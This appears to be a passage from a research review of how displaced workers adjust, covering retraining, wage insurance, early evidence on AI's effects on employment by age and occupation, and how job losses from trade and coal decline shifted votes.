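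Hyman ends by asking why so few eligible workers take up retraining if it pays so well. One possible answer is that workers are reluctant to leave their trade, which would also fit the flat college enrolment in Appalachia after the coal jobs disappeared. But some workers may never learn that they qualify, and some families may not be able to live on benefits for two years. Hyman compares approved workers with rejected ones, so the study can't explain why some approved workers didn't retrain.

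### Courses tied to a particular industry

Lawrence Katz, who described the problem to a reporter as an "identity mismatch", later worked with Roth and colleagues to review randomised trials of programmes that each train people for one growing industry (*Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?*, 2021). These programmes screen applicants, teach job skills, coach people on workplace behaviour and help them find jobs through staff who know local employers. The four trials randomly assigned 6,465 applicants to a programme or a comparison group.

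| Evaluation | Industries | Earnings gain in year 2 | Latest gain measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| WorkAdvance | IT, health care, manufacturing, transport, environmental clean-up | 14% | 12% (years 6–7) |
| Sectoral Employment Impact Study | IT, health care, construction, manufacturing | 29% | none after year 2 |
| Year Up | IT, business and finance | 39% | 34% (year 5) |
| Project Quest | Health care | still in training | 15% (year 11) |

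These are among the largest gains any American training programme has produced, and unlike those in Hyman's study, they have largely lasted. But one WorkAdvance provider, which trained people in environmental clean-up, had little effect on earnings.

The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs. WorkAdvance raised employment by about five percentage points in the second year, but that effect had faded by the fifth. Most participants would have found some job anyway. The trials are therefore good evidence that skills and contacts limit earnings, but weaker evidence about why some people stop working altogether.

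Screening further limits how widely the WorkAdvance results apply. Depending on the provider, applicants had to pass a drug test and have sixth- to tenth-grade reading and maths skills, or a high-school diploma. They also had to attend interviews and information sessions, which tends to weed out less motivated people. The researchers randomised applicants only after this screening. The results therefore describe people who wanted to work in the industry and were able to finish the course, and a machinist who thinks of hospital work as women's work would not have been in either group.

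The applicants had also sorted themselves by sex, with mostly women in the health-care programmes and mostly men in IT and manufacturing. Identity could explain this, but so could differences in experience, in where the organisations advertised and in whom applicants expected employers to hire. As in Delfino's recruitment of social workers, most of the sorting happened before the experiment began. Most participants were low-income Black or Hispanic adults, and Year Up took only people aged 18 to 24, so few of them resembled a factory worker laid off at fifty.

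The trials offer some support for the idea that employers' choices matter. Katz and colleagues think the programmes worked partly because their staff vouched for people whom high-paying firms would not normally consider. But placement alone does not seem to have been enough. Two WorkAdvance sites initially placed people in jobs before training them and later shifted towards training first, and the results suggest that the training was crucial. A former miner who wants hospital work may therefore need both a certificate and someone to recommend him to the hospital.

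### Suggesting other occupations

Some people may search too narrowly because they don't know which other jobs they could do. Michèle Belot, Philipp Kircher and Paul Muller tested this in a study published in 2019. They invited job seekers in Edinburgh to search for real vacancies at weekly sessions over twelve weeks. Half of them saw suggestions of occupations related to the one they wanted, based on data about which jobs people move between and which skills carry over.

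The suggestions broadened people's searches and brought them more interviews. The gains were largest for those who had been searching narrowly and had been out of work for a few months. They most resemble Katz's waiting man, and some were evidently waiting because nobody had shown them an alternative. The trial was too small to establish whether the suggestions helped more people find jobs.

It was also a weak test of whether identity limits occupational switching. Advice based on the moves people in an occupation usually make will seldom include care aide jobs for machinists, because few machinists take them. A machinist might happily add warehouse supervisor to his job search and still refuse to consider working in a nursing home.

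Advice can also help one job seeker at another's expense. In a large Danish trial of online advice, Steffen Altmann and colleagues found that hours and earnings rose where fewer than half of the local job seekers received it. Where more did, they competed for the same vacancies and much of the benefit disappeared. Katz and colleagues describe a similar result from France, where Bruno Crépon and others tested job-search assistance for young unemployed people. Those who got help took jobs that others would have had, but only in places with high unemployment.

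After a mine closes, a town is likely to resemble the French areas with high unemployment. Better information might change which miners get the few vacancies without changing how many are out of work. If job-search advice fails there, the shortage of jobs is enough to explain why.

### Paying part of the lost wage

Wage insurance is the most direct test of whether low pay keeps people from taking available jobs. The American version, part of Trade Adjustment Assistance, covers workers aged 50 or over who take a job that pays less than the one they lost. It pays half the difference for up to two years.

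In *Wage Insurance for Displaced Workers*, Hyman, Kovak and Leive compared workers just old enough to qualify with workers slightly too young. Eligibility made people more likely to have a job in the first two years and raised their total earnings over the longer term, mostly because they spent less time out of work. In *Wage Insurance* (2024), they explain that the programme paid for itself because the government collected more tax and paid out less in other benefits.

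Of the workers studied, these most resemble the man in the usual example, since they were around fifty and had lost their jobs to trade. Pay kept some of them out of work, and a temporary payment was enough to bring them back. By contrast, most of Oh's labourers in Odisha would either do another caste's task for a small bonus or refuse it whatever the bonus.

The results also fit a standard job-search model with no term for identity. This is limited evidence against a role for identity, because reluctance to take a job that conflicts with one's identity can't be distinguished from a high value of not working, either in such a model or with the acceptance rule.

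Wage insurance could in principle be a sharper test of men's reluctance to do women's work, because it adds most to the worst-paid jobs. Suppose a machinist who earned $27 an hour can now get $17 as a care aide or $21 in a warehouse. Insurance raises these to $22 and $24, so the warehouse's advantage falls from $4 to $2. If this does not lead more men like him to choose care, pay was probably not their main reason for preferring the warehouse. The published headline results cover employment and earnings, but not which occupations people entered or whether men and women responded differently.

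### Workers from occupations exposed to AI

The programmes discussed so far mostly served people who had lost factory jobs or had low-paid work. In *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) asked whether retraining also works for people whose old occupations involve many tasks that AI could do. Among trainees in the main federal job-training programmes, the most common of these occupations were customer service representative, cashier and office clerk.

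One study compared trainees who left training programmes between 2012 and 2023 with people who had received only help with job search, matched on previous type of occupation, sex, age, education and other characteristics. In the nine months after the programme, trainees from occupations highly exposed to AI earned about $1,470 more per quarter than their matches, or roughly 14 percent of their earlier pay. Trainees from less exposed occupations earned about $1,950 more per quarter than theirs.

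The occupation people trained for made a larger difference. People who trained for less exposed occupations gained $2,270 per quarter, compared with $1,040 for those who trained for highly exposed ones. In a revised version, Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) report that the gain for workers from exposed occupations rose from about $1,000 per quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–24. They attribute the increase mainly to workers moving into occupations less exposed to AI.

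Hyman and his co-authors also estimate that 25 to 40 percent of occupations are "AI-retrainable". They count an occupation as AI-retrainable if, relative to the matched job seeker, the typical trainee leaving it moved into work at least as exposed to AI and gained pay. The term does not mean that the trainee learned to use AI. Among occupations that were highly exposed to begin with, the share is a little over a fifth.

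Caseworkers, not random assignment, decided who could train, and they may have picked the most motivated people. Among people from exposed occupations, 30 percent of the trainees had a job when they entered the programme, compared with 20 percent of their matches. However, the two groups had earned almost the same before the programme. The main sample includes only people with earnings in every quarter observed, so it leaves out anyone who stopped working, the outcome the identity explanation is about. Adding people with no earnings gives nearly the same gains, but a gain in average earnings doesn't show how many people gave up on work.

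The gains were also concentrated in the years when employers were struggling to find staff. Hyman and his co-authors suggest that a training certificate counts for more when firms have to consider people they would usually pass over. If AI displaced many office workers at once, employers might be much choosier, and the gains might be smaller than in 2022.

The August 2025 version contains no estimates of the return to training by sex, or by whether men or women mostly do the new job. Such estimates could matter because former customer service representatives often moved into physical jobs such as driving trucks and moving freight. Most workers in office and administrative support, which includes customer service, are women, whereas most truck drivers are men. Many women may therefore have moved into mostly male jobs, but the paper does not split the moves by sex either, and men who left customer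 service could account for all of them.

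## Early data on AI and what past displacement predicts about who loses

Data up to mid-2026 show little sign that AI has pushed large numbers of Americans out of jobs they already held, but they suggest that some young people missed out on jobs they would otherwise have got. To look for such effects, researchers sort occupations by AI exposure, the share of an occupation's tasks that AI could perform or speed up. High exposure does not necessarily lead to job loss, since a tool that makes accountants faster may also lead clients to buy more accounting.

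### Fewer first jobs

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, tracked 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers a month at firms that use ADP for payroll. Between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026, employment of 22-to-25-year-olds fell by about 11 percent in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10 percent in the other three. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19 percent lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others. This gap was 15 percent in July 2025.

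Experienced workers show no comparable gap, and total employment in the sample rose by about 6 percent. The gap among the young comes mainly from firms hiring fewer of them, not from more of them leaving or losing their jobs. A firm that stops recruiting graduates will have no employees aged 22 to 25 within four years, even if it never dismisses anyone. Displacement statistics do not count the young people who miss out on these jobs, just as they did not count the 18-year-olds whom shrinking factories did not take on.

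Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these numbers as descriptive, not as estimates of what AI caused. The gap shrinks when they adjust for the education that occupations require, and it is larger in the ADP records than in national surveys. More and less exposed occupations had also begun to diverge before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. A Brookings review cites research finding that job postings in exposed occupations started falling in 2022, before ChatGPT, as interest rates rose. But the gap in the payroll records kept widening long after interest rates peaked. It is also concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks rather than to assist with them, which interest rates would not explain.

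Evidence on new graduates is mixed. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, reports that employment of new graduates with the degrees most exposed to AI initially fell by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13 percent, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, found no significant rise in recent graduates' unemployment in the summer of 2026 relative to either older graduates or young people without degrees. The rate was nearly two points higher when it included those who said they wanted a job but were not officially unemployed, but this broader measure did not show a rise either.

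Both results could be right. Fairlie and Wu's main comparison covers all recent graduates, so the average could hide worse outcomes in a few subjects. A marketing graduate who takes a shop job also counts as employed, although she earns less than she expected. If many graduates are doing this, they are accepting lower-status work rather than refusing it.

### Longer searches but little sign of exit

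Among people already in the labour force, unemployment has risen more in occupations exposed to AI, especially for the young. Kaymak (2026), in *Job Finding and Unemployment in the Age of AI*, attributes this to people taking longer to find work, not to faster job loss.

Ahn and Carollo (2026), two Federal Reserve economists, reached a similar conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, using the government's monthly household survey. They report that the unemployment rate rose after late 2022 by 1.4 percentage points in occupations with at least three-quarters of their tasks exposed to AI, such as programming and data entry. It rose by about 0.6 points where half to three-quarters of tasks were exposed, and by 0.4 points in the rest. The most exposed group is only 4 percent of the labour force, and exposed workers still have lower unemployment than others.

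Unemployment can rise in this way without any extra layoffs. If a share s of workers lose their jobs each month and a share f of the unemployed find one, the unemployment rate settles at about

s ÷ (s + f)

For exposed workers in industries that use AI heavily, the rate of entering unemployment (s) averaged 0.7 percent and the rate of leaving it (f) averaged 22.9 percent between 2012 and 2026, which gives an unemployment rate of about 3 percent. If f fell to a hypothetical 17 percent, the unemployment rate would rise to about 4 percent with the same number of layoffs.

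Fewer openings are a more likely explanation for the longer searches than displaced programmers holding out for the kind of job they had lost. If exposed workers were mostly turning jobs down, unfilled vacancies should have piled up. Instead, vacancies per unemployed person in exposed jobs have stayed below their pre-pandemic level since 2023, while they have largely recovered for less exposed workers. Ahn and Carollo also saw some recovery in hiring in the first half of 2026, which they think may reflect less uncertainty about what AI can do.

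There is little sign so far that exposed workers are giving up on work. Ahn and Carollo found that they are less likely than other workers to leave the labour force, but this is weak evidence about AI because exposed workers are also better educated and better paid. *AI and Jobs* (Eckhardt and Goldschlag, 2025) tracks changes over time and finds that the share of the most exposed workers who had left the labour force a year later was roughly flat after 2022. These workers were also less likely than in 2018 to move into less exposed occupations.

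Eckhardt and Goldschlag even found that unemployment rose less for the most exposed fifth of workers (0.30 points) than for the least exposed fifth (0.94 points). Their data stop in early 2025, and the result depends on how they measure exposure. With the measure Ahn and Carollo prefer, unemployment rose about 0.2 points more for exposed workers than for others. The disagreement has continued, and in October 2026 the Yale Budget Lab found no clear effect of AI on employment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

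The best evidence of people stopping work concerns those aged 55 and over. Sanzenbacher (2026), in *Are the Careers of Older Workers Being Cut Short by AI?*, followed older people in the same household survey for a year. The table shows his model's estimates of the chance that someone in each job is no longer working a year later, allowing only for changes linked to AI exposure.

| Occupation | Before ChatGPT | Since ChatGPT |
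|---|---|---|
| Painters | 13.5% | 13.7% |
| Nursing and home health aides | 14.8% | 15.4% |
| Maintenance and repair workers | 12.3% | 13.4% |
| Management analysts | 10.5% | 12.2% |
| Accountants and auditors | 9.9% | 12.1% |
| Computer programmers | 8.7% | 11.1% |

Sanzenbacher concludes that the extra people who stopped working became unemployed rather than leaving the labour force. That may be too confident. A standard increase in exposure raised moves from work into unemployment and moves out of the labour force by an estimated 0.28 points each. Only the unemployment estimate was precise enough to distinguish from zero, but labour force exit may have risen too. He also warns that federal research cuts may have hit exposed jobs and inflated the result.

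Older aides still stop working more often than older accountants, probably in part because the work is physical. So a displaced 58-year-old accountant who becomes a home care aide would enter a job that people her age tend to leave. The Pension Research Council's *Artificial Intelligence and Older Workers* describes older workers as better placed than younger ones to benefit from AI but less able to adjust when it disrupts their jobs.

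### Moving from one shrinking occupation to another

Switching occupation does not help for long if the new one is also shrinking. In *AI-Accelerated Occupational Decline and the Mobility Trap*, Song, Brand and colleagues (2026) studied Americans in highly exposed occupations between 2018 and 2024. They classed occupations as growing, stable or declining using the government's ten-year projections. They found that people who leave a declining occupation are 5.2 times more likely to enter another declining one than a growing one.

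The 5.2 figure is easy to misread because it is one odds ratio divided by another, and both compare people leaving declining occupations with people leaving stable ones. The model also adjusts for how many jobs each destination offers. The raw shares differ much less. Among people who left a declining occupation, Song and colleagues report that 38 percent entered another declining one, and their figures imply that about 28 percent entered a growing one.

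About 70 percent of workers who left one declining occupation for another did not move to one where the typical wage was at least 5 percent higher. For moves from a declining to a growing occupation, the share was 57 percent. These estimates are for white workers aged 35 to 56 with a high-school diploma, and most of the data predate widespread use of AI at work.

A secretary who becomes a receptionist makes this kind of move. The new job suits her skills and has the same workplace norms, she hears about it from people she knows, and the employer can easily see that she is qualified. Any of these factors could produce the pattern, so it does not show that reluctance to do other kinds of work keeps people in shrinking fields. It does suggest that many displaced clerks would first move to another office job.

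### Who has the means to adjust

*How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?* (Manning and Aguirre, 2026) presents an index of adaptive capacity, which estimates how well workers in an occupation could cope with losing their jobs. The index has four components and covers 356 occupations and 96 percent of the US workforce.

- **Savings:** the wealth, net of debts, that a typical worker in the occupation could draw on quickly.
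- **Transferable skills:** how closely the occupation's skills match those of other occupations, with more weight on occupations that the government expects to grow.
- **Local density:** how many opportunities there are where these workers live.
- **Age:** the share of workers aged 55 or over, which lowers the score.

About 37.1 million US workers are in the quarter of the workforce most exposed to AI. Of these, 26.5 million are in occupations that score above the median for adaptive capacity, such as software developer, lawyer and financial manager. Another 6.1 million are in occupations in the bottom quarter for adaptive capacity. *Measuring US workers’ capacity to adapt to AI-driven job displacement* (Manning, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) reports that 86 percent of them are women. The largest occupations in this group are office clerks (2.5 million) and secretaries and administrative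 assistants (1.7 million).

These scores describe occupations, so a person can be much better or worse placed than their occupation's score. Manning and colleagues contrast a 30-year-old network architect with varied experience in San Francisco with a 56-year-old who has the same job title but has spent his career at one small firm.

Savings let people pay the rent while they look for a good job, which is why Manning and Aguirre count them as a strength, but they also raise the lowest wage a person will accept. Workers in high-scoring occupations could therefore go longer without work. Some of that time would be spent successfully searching for a better job, and some might be spent waiting for a kind of job that is not coming back.

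The index does not measure whether possible destination jobs are seen as men's or women's work, or as high or low status. A receptionist's occupation scores higher if her skills resemble those of care aides and the government expects care jobs to grow. The score would be the same if she saw care work as a step down, or if she wanted to become an electrician and no firm would hire a woman. Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the index leaves out the loss of meaning and identity that comes with losing a job. Identity can also affect which jobs someone will take next, which would change the outcome the index is meant to predict.

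### What earlier displacement suggests about exposed workers

No study here has followed a large group of workers displaced by AI for long enough to see where they end up. The predictions below are inferred from studies of factory workers and miners, and from experiments, and some have much firmer support than others.

Most displaced clerks would probably work again, many of them for less. Most factory workers threatened by imports stayed in work, but the low-paid ones lost the most employment, and clerks with modest savings and narrow skills are more like that group than like the average factory worker. The inference is less certain for clerks in their late fifties, because older miners lost more years of work than younger ones, and Sanzenbacher's results are consistent with this.

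This also suggests that men's refusal to do care work would explain little of what happens to the 6.1 million, because most of them are women. Two other barriers look more likely to matter.

Status is one reason a displaced worker might refuse a new job. Oh's labourers most resisted the tasks of lower-ranked castes, and a legal secretary might similarly object to working as an aide who washes strangers because it seems beneath her. She might also refuse because of low pay. If the aide's job pays about as much as her old one, status is a more plausible reason, and so are physical strain and the loss of regular hours.

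The other barrier is entry into male-dominated trades, where the evidence points more to employers than to women's reluctance. In Yavorsky's audit, women who applied for male-dominated working-class jobs were at a disadvantage, and in Suh's studies women lost less interest than men when researchers presented a job as suited to the other sex. This suggests that a programme to train clerks as electricians would need to persuade contractors as well as clerks.

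Professionals are a different case. Men and women are about equally represented in Eckhardt and Goldschlag's most exposed fifth of workers, and a displaced software developer probably has options other than home care or no job. The former BT engineers kept their occupational identity because other firms still needed telephone engineers. If AI reduces demand for programmers at every firm, programmers with an equally strong identity could search for longer. Their long searches would reflect savings, pride and a shortage of openings, and current data cannot separate these.

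A few people have already changed their career plans. *Fearing AI, young workers retrain for hands-on jobs* (Yoder 2026) describes Keon Davis, a marketing student who saw ChatGPT take over tasks he had done in a summer internship. He joined Teach for America and is in his third year of teaching third grade in New York. He entered a mostly female occupation but probably did not change social class, because teaching requires a degree. Torre found that men were especially likely to leave elementary teaching, so it would be useful to know what men like him are doing in ten years.

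Yoder also reports that applications to Teachers of Tomorrow, a teacher-training programme, rose 30 percent in 2026, and that many entrants told the organisation they feared AI would eliminate their old jobs. These cases show only that such moves happen, and Yoder notes that researchers have little data on how many people are retraining because of AI.

### Why speed and place matter

An occupation can shrink without layoffs if it shrinks slowly enough. In Song and colleagues' data, about 10 percent of workers in declining occupations changed occupation within a year. If employers stopped replacing those who left, 1,000 clerks would fall to 900 after one year and about 730 after three, with nobody laid off. If AI allowed employers to manage with 700 clerks after one year, they would lay off about 200.

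In the slow case, the people who lose are mostly those who don't get hired, as in the payroll data. Identity would then matter mainly when young people choose a course or a first job. In the fast case, experienced clerks have to change occupation in middle age, and the evidence from factories and mines is more relevant.

The arithmetic is too optimistic for industries that close whole workplaces at once. American coal employment fell by more than half in a decade, or roughly 7 percent a year, which is slower than the rate at which clerks leave their occupations. Miners still lost heavily, probably because a mine lays off everyone when it closes and few miners leave such well-paid jobs voluntarily. An office can more easily cut jobs gradually. People also change jobs less often when other firms are not hiring, so fewer clerks would leave voluntarily just when employers needed fewer of them.

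Places that lost factories to imports took more than a decade to regain jobs, and most of the new jobs went to new entrants. AI has so far reduced the hiring of young entrants in exposed work. A similar recovery is still possible, because the jobs that grew in those places were largely in health care, schools and shops rather than in factories. Young people's employment has grown in less exposed occupations, which may be an early stage of such a shift. That growth has not yet offset the losses, and total employment of 22-to-25-year-olds in the ADP sample is still about 2 percent lower than in November 2022.

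AI should do less damage to any one town than the decline of coal did, because the jobs at risk are more spread out. Coal provided more than a fifth of all jobs in the most dependent American counties. Exposed occupations whose workers have low adaptive capacity make up 2.4 to 6.9 percent of jobs in a metropolitan area, and their share is largest in college towns and state capitals such as Laramie, Wyoming, and Springfield, Illinois. Local shops would therefore lose fewer customers than they did when a mine closed. Brookings suggests that people displaced from clerical jobs might still find plenty of work nearby.

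Having other employers nearby helps a clerk who is willing to change occupation. It helps less if she wants to remain a clerk, because those employers can use the same software. A miner could look for a region where mines were still hiring, but if AI reduces clerical work everywhere at once, moving will not help clerks much. Researchers found the harm from imports by comparing regions, and that method would then reveal less of the harm from AI.

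The professional jobs most exposed to AI are less evenly spread. Ahn and Carollo find that exposed jobs in industries that use AI heavily are concentrated in large metropolitan areas. Large cities offer more alternative jobs, but a fall in demand for programmers would affect Seattle and San Jose more than Springfield.

### Two views of the pace

Forecasters disagree widely about how much time workers will have. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, barring a deliberate and substantial slowdown in development. It gives a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

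Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan also expect AI to keep improving quickly, but in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) they argue that its effects will arrive only as fast as people and organisations change. In *Thoughts on AI’s Impact on the Labor Market, as of October 2026*, the labour economist Guy Berger similarly expects jobs to change over "years and probably decades", with individual occupations sometimes changing fast. He does not expect persistent mass unemployment.

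The AI Futures Project's forecast covers what AI will be able to do, not how many people will lose their jobs. A bank might take years to reorganise its back office around a system that could already do the work. The two views make different predictions about workers only if employers adopt AI almost as fast as it improves. The table assumes that they do in the fast case, and its entries are also inferences.

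| Prediction | Slow spread | Fast spread |
|---|---|---|
| Employers cut entry-level hiring before they lay people off | Holds | Holds, but layoffs soon follow |
| Low-paid and older clerks lose more work than other displaced workers | Holds | Holds while other occupations are still hiring |
| Adaptive capacity shows who will cope | Holds roughly | Weaker, because related occupations shrink together |
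| New entrants restore employment over a decade or more | Possible | Too slow to help people displaced now |
| Reluctance to enter coded jobs raises non-employment | Holds where those jobs go unfilled | Depends on how many such jobs there are |

Manning and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence behind their adaptive capacity index comes mostly from local layoffs, after which other occupations carried on as before. If AI made the same skills redundant in many occupations at once, the number of available jobs might matter more than job seekers' traits.

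The effect of identity on employment also depends on how many jobs are open. Suppose 100 clerks lose their jobs, 20 of them would never do care work, and care is the only field hiring. If care agencies have 120 openings, the 80 willing clerks all find work and the other 20 do not, so reluctance accounts for all of the non-employment. If the agencies have only 50 openings, 50 clerks are out of work whether or not anyone is reluctant, and reluctance affects only which ones.

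## Political behaviour after job loss and what it suggests about AI

A displaced worker who won't take a care job, or can't get one, can still vote for a politician who promises to bring the old job back. Job losses seem to change votes, but researchers disagree about whether the cause is lost money or lost standing. The two are as hard to separate here as they were in explaining why workers refuse jobs.

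### Votes in places that lost jobs

Most of the American evidence comes from comparing places. Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020), in *Importing Political Polarization?*, measured Chinese import competition much as they had in their employment studies. Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues (2024), in *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals*, compared counties by how much their industries had relied on American tariffs on Mexican goods. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) removed those tariffs from 1994.

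*Gone For Good* (Baccini and Weymouth, 2021) compared counties by factory layoffs between 2012 and 2015. *Sources of Partisan Change* (Gazmararian, 2023), a manuscript of a 2025 article, compared coal counties with similar neighbouring counties before and after 2008, when cheap shale gas began to replace coal in power stations.

| Shock | Comparison | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| Chinese imports, 2000–2016 | Counties at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure | Republican presidential share up 1.0 point |
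| NAFTA, from 1994 | Most and least exposed quarters of counties | Republican House share up 4.4 points |
| Decline of coal, from 2008 | Coal counties and their neighbours | Republican presidential share up 4.9 points |
| Layoffs of white factory workers, 2012–2015 | Actual layoffs and a scenario with few layoffs anywhere | Democratic presidential share 3.6 percent lower |

The NAFTA figure comes from the working-paper version, Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues (2021). The usual margin of error for the import estimate includes zero.

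Imports changed who won seats in Congress more than they changed the parties' shares of the vote. By 2016, a district at the 75th percentile of import exposure had become 13 percentage points more likely than one at the 25th to elect a conservative Republican, though this estimate is also imprecise. The conservatives' gains came mostly at the expense of moderate Democrats. The Republican share of the congressional vote hardly changed, because Democratic gains in less competitive races offset Republican gains in close ones.

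Autor and colleagues found that job losses helped conservative Republicans in counties where most adults were white. In the other counties, job losses made liberal Democrats 21 points more likely to win, and almost all of that gain came from moderate Democrats.

These comparisons, like the regional studies of employment, don't show whose behaviour changed. White men without degrees made up a falling share of the workforce in places hit by trade, so growth in their numbers is unlikely to explain the shift. Gazmararian estimated how much migration and deaths could have changed the electorate in coal counties, and concluded that most of the shift came from people changing party or starting to vote.

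NAFTA provides the clearest evidence on timing. The most exposed counties had been the most Democratic in House elections. They shifted toward the Republicans while President Bill Clinton, a Democrat, was pushing the agreement through Congress, and by 2000 they were at least as Republican as the rest. The estimated effect shrinks after adjusting for how many residents had a degree in 1990.

Choi and colleagues also used a survey of the same people in 1992 and 1994. Those who wanted limits on imports moved towards the Republicans. Few of them could have lost a job to NAFTA by then, because it had only just taken effect. In the American Economic Association's *The political consequences of NAFTA* (2024), Gavin Wright, one of the researchers, distinguishes immediate anger at the agreement from a slower reaction as jobs were lost.

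Voters may punish whichever party holds the presidency when jobs disappear. That would fit NAFTA under Clinton, and coal and factory layoffs under Barack Obama. It fits the China results less well, because counties exposed to Chinese competition moved towards the Republican candidate between 2000 and 2008, when a Republican was president. But Yi Che and colleagues, who studied earlier elections and used a different measure of exposure, found that competition from China helped Democrats. Choi and colleagues suspect that NAFTA had a clearer effect because it got more publicity. Between the 1980s and 2005, 1992 and 1993 were the only years when all three main television networks substantially increased their coverage of trade, imports and jobs.

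### The same layoffs, different votes

Baccini and Weymouth combined layoff records with a survey of about 63,600 Americans after the 2016 election. For each extra factory layoff per 100 workers in a county, white respondents' likelihood of having voted for Hillary Clinton fell by half to two-thirds of a percentage point relative to other respondents. Black voters were more likely than white voters to choose Clinton where layoffs were high.

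Black workers lost factory jobs at a higher rate than white workers. They held 10 percent of the jobs and suffered 13 percent of the losses, while white workers held 81 percent and suffered 74 percent. If lost wages alone determined votes, Black voters in these counties should have moved at least as far towards the Republicans as white voters did.

Baccini and Weymouth argue that many white Americans saw factory jobs as a mark of their group's position, so closures threatened their status as well as their income. The survey evidence for this is indirect. White people in places with more layoffs were more likely to say that the economy was weak, that the country was on the wrong track and that the average person had little chance to get ahead, but someone could believe all of this without feeling that white people had lost status.

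Autor and colleagues give another explanation, which doesn't depend on a loss of status. Closures reduce local tax revenue and increase claims for government help, so groups compete harder for public money. If white voters expect Republicans to favour them and Black voters expect Democrats to favour them, the same closure will push the two groups towards opposite parties. Autor and colleagues say they can't definitively separate this explanation from one based on identity.

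### Standing or money

The political scientists Noam Gidron and Peter Hall argued in 2017 that men without degrees had lost social standing relative to other groups in many rich democracies. In surveys that asked people to place themselves on a social ladder, they found that those who placed themselves lower were more likely to support the radical right. This is a correlation, and a man who is short of money may also place himself low on the ladder.

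Thomas Kurer (2020) followed individuals in Britain, Germany and Switzerland and found that support for right-wing populists came mainly from people who still held routine jobs in shrinking occupations, not from those who had already lost them. On this account, a worker who expects to lose his job is a more typical populist voter than one who has been laid off.

Massimo Anelli, Italo Colantone and Piero Stanig (2021) reached a compatible result for robots in western Europe. They estimated each person's vulnerability to robots from the jobs that people with a similar background used to do and how fast the country was installing robots. More vulnerable people were more likely to support the radical right. The measure doesn't depend on anyone having been laid off, so it captures the threat of job loss as well as job loss itself.

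Diana Mutz argued most strongly for the status explanation in a 2018 article, *Status threat, not economic hardship, explains the 2016 presidential vote*. She used surveys of the same Americans in 2012 and 2016. Changes in their personal finances did little to predict who moved towards Donald Trump, but their views on matters such as trade and China predicted it better. She interpreted those views as concern that white Americans and the United States were losing their dominance.

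The sociologist Stephen Morgan reanalysed Mutz's data and disagreed with her. Someone who worries about trade with China, for example, may be worried about their job. Morgan concluded that one of her two surveys couldn't separate economic interests from status threat, and that the other was consistent with economic interests mattering at least as much as status threat.

Even perfect measures would leave a problem, because job loss can lower a person's standing. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a factory lays off a tenth of a town's workers. Of those laid off, 40 percent come to feel that people like them have lost standing, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Whether or not they lost a job, people who feel this have a 20 percent chance of switching party, and people who don't have a 5 percent chance.

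In this town, 11 percent of the laid-off workers switch their votes, compared with 6.5 percent of the others. But if a researcher compares only people who feel the same about their social status, the layoffs appear to have no effect. She might report that status explains the votes and hardship doesn't, although fewer people would have switched if the factory had stayed open.

Compensation partly tests whether lost income explains the political shift, since it replaces income without restoring the job. Gazmararian found that coal counties moved towards the Republicans whether or not they received federal grants for places losing coal. This is weak evidence against a purely financial explanation, because the grants started years after coal began to decline and the government never fully carried out the programme. Social Security also replaced little of what the miners lost, so nobody has yet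 observed how a coal county votes after its miners have been fully compensated.

### Whom people blame

The political effect of a closure also depends on what people think caused it. The best estimate is that cheap gas accounts for 92 percent of the fall in American coal production. In 60 interviews in south-western Pennsylvania, miners, other residents and politicians tended to blame environmental rules instead. Local news reports on mine closures did the same. Voters associated those rules with the Democrats, and Republicans encouraged this association.

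Gazmararian proposes that people blame the causes they can see. A miner can see the scrubbers a power station had to install, but not an electricity company's decision to buy gas. If this is right, coal counties should have shifted less towards the Republicans where gas was more visible, and those close to new gas-fired power stations did shift less. Distance from a power station is a rough measure of what people know, so this supports the theory but does not settle it.

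Job loss alone did not produce the shift. After 2008, counties with large layoffs outside coal did not move towards the Republicans in the same way, and neither did counties that mined iron, silver or sandstone. The coal bust of the 1980s had not turned miners into Republicans either. Their union was then campaigning against Ronald Reagan's mine safety policies, and its magazine urged members to vote as if their lives depended on it.

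Unions can therefore affect which party gains. Ternullo (2024) argues in *What We Get Wrong About White Workers* that long traditions of labour militancy explain why some Midwestern towns that lost their factories did not turn to the right. Such traditions can't easily help workers who have never had a union.

Gazmararian cites research by Nicole Wu and by Mutz finding that Americans whose jobs were at risk from machines largely blamed trade and immigrants rather than automation. This might explain how robots could increase support for parties that campaign mainly against immigration.

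It is less clear whom people will blame for jobs lost to AI. A clerk who spends a year correcting the software that then replaces her knows why she lost her job and that her employer made the choice. But a graduate who applies for 100 jobs and hears nothing can't tell whether AI, interest rates or foreign competition is responsible. The graduate's experience seems more common so far, which gives politicians a lot of room to influence whom people blame.

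### What voters and parties say about AI

*Will AI Take My Job?* (2025), a study of Latin America, cites a 2024 British survey in which over 70 percent of respondents were concerned that AI would cause unemployment. Such concern does not necessarily change how people vote.

Jacobs surveyed 8,234 adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India for *What is Work For?* (2026). He works at Oxford University and Google DeepMind, and DeepMind supported the survey. He sorted workers by what they valued most about their jobs: pay, purpose, company or status. Expecting AI to replace one's own job had no clear link with intending to vote for a right-wing or populist party in any of these four groups.

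One reason may be that people who expect AI to replace their job don't always dread it. Among people who expected to be replaced, roughly half of those who valued purpose, company or status thought AI would increase the work available in their industry, compared with 23 percent of those who worked mainly for pay.

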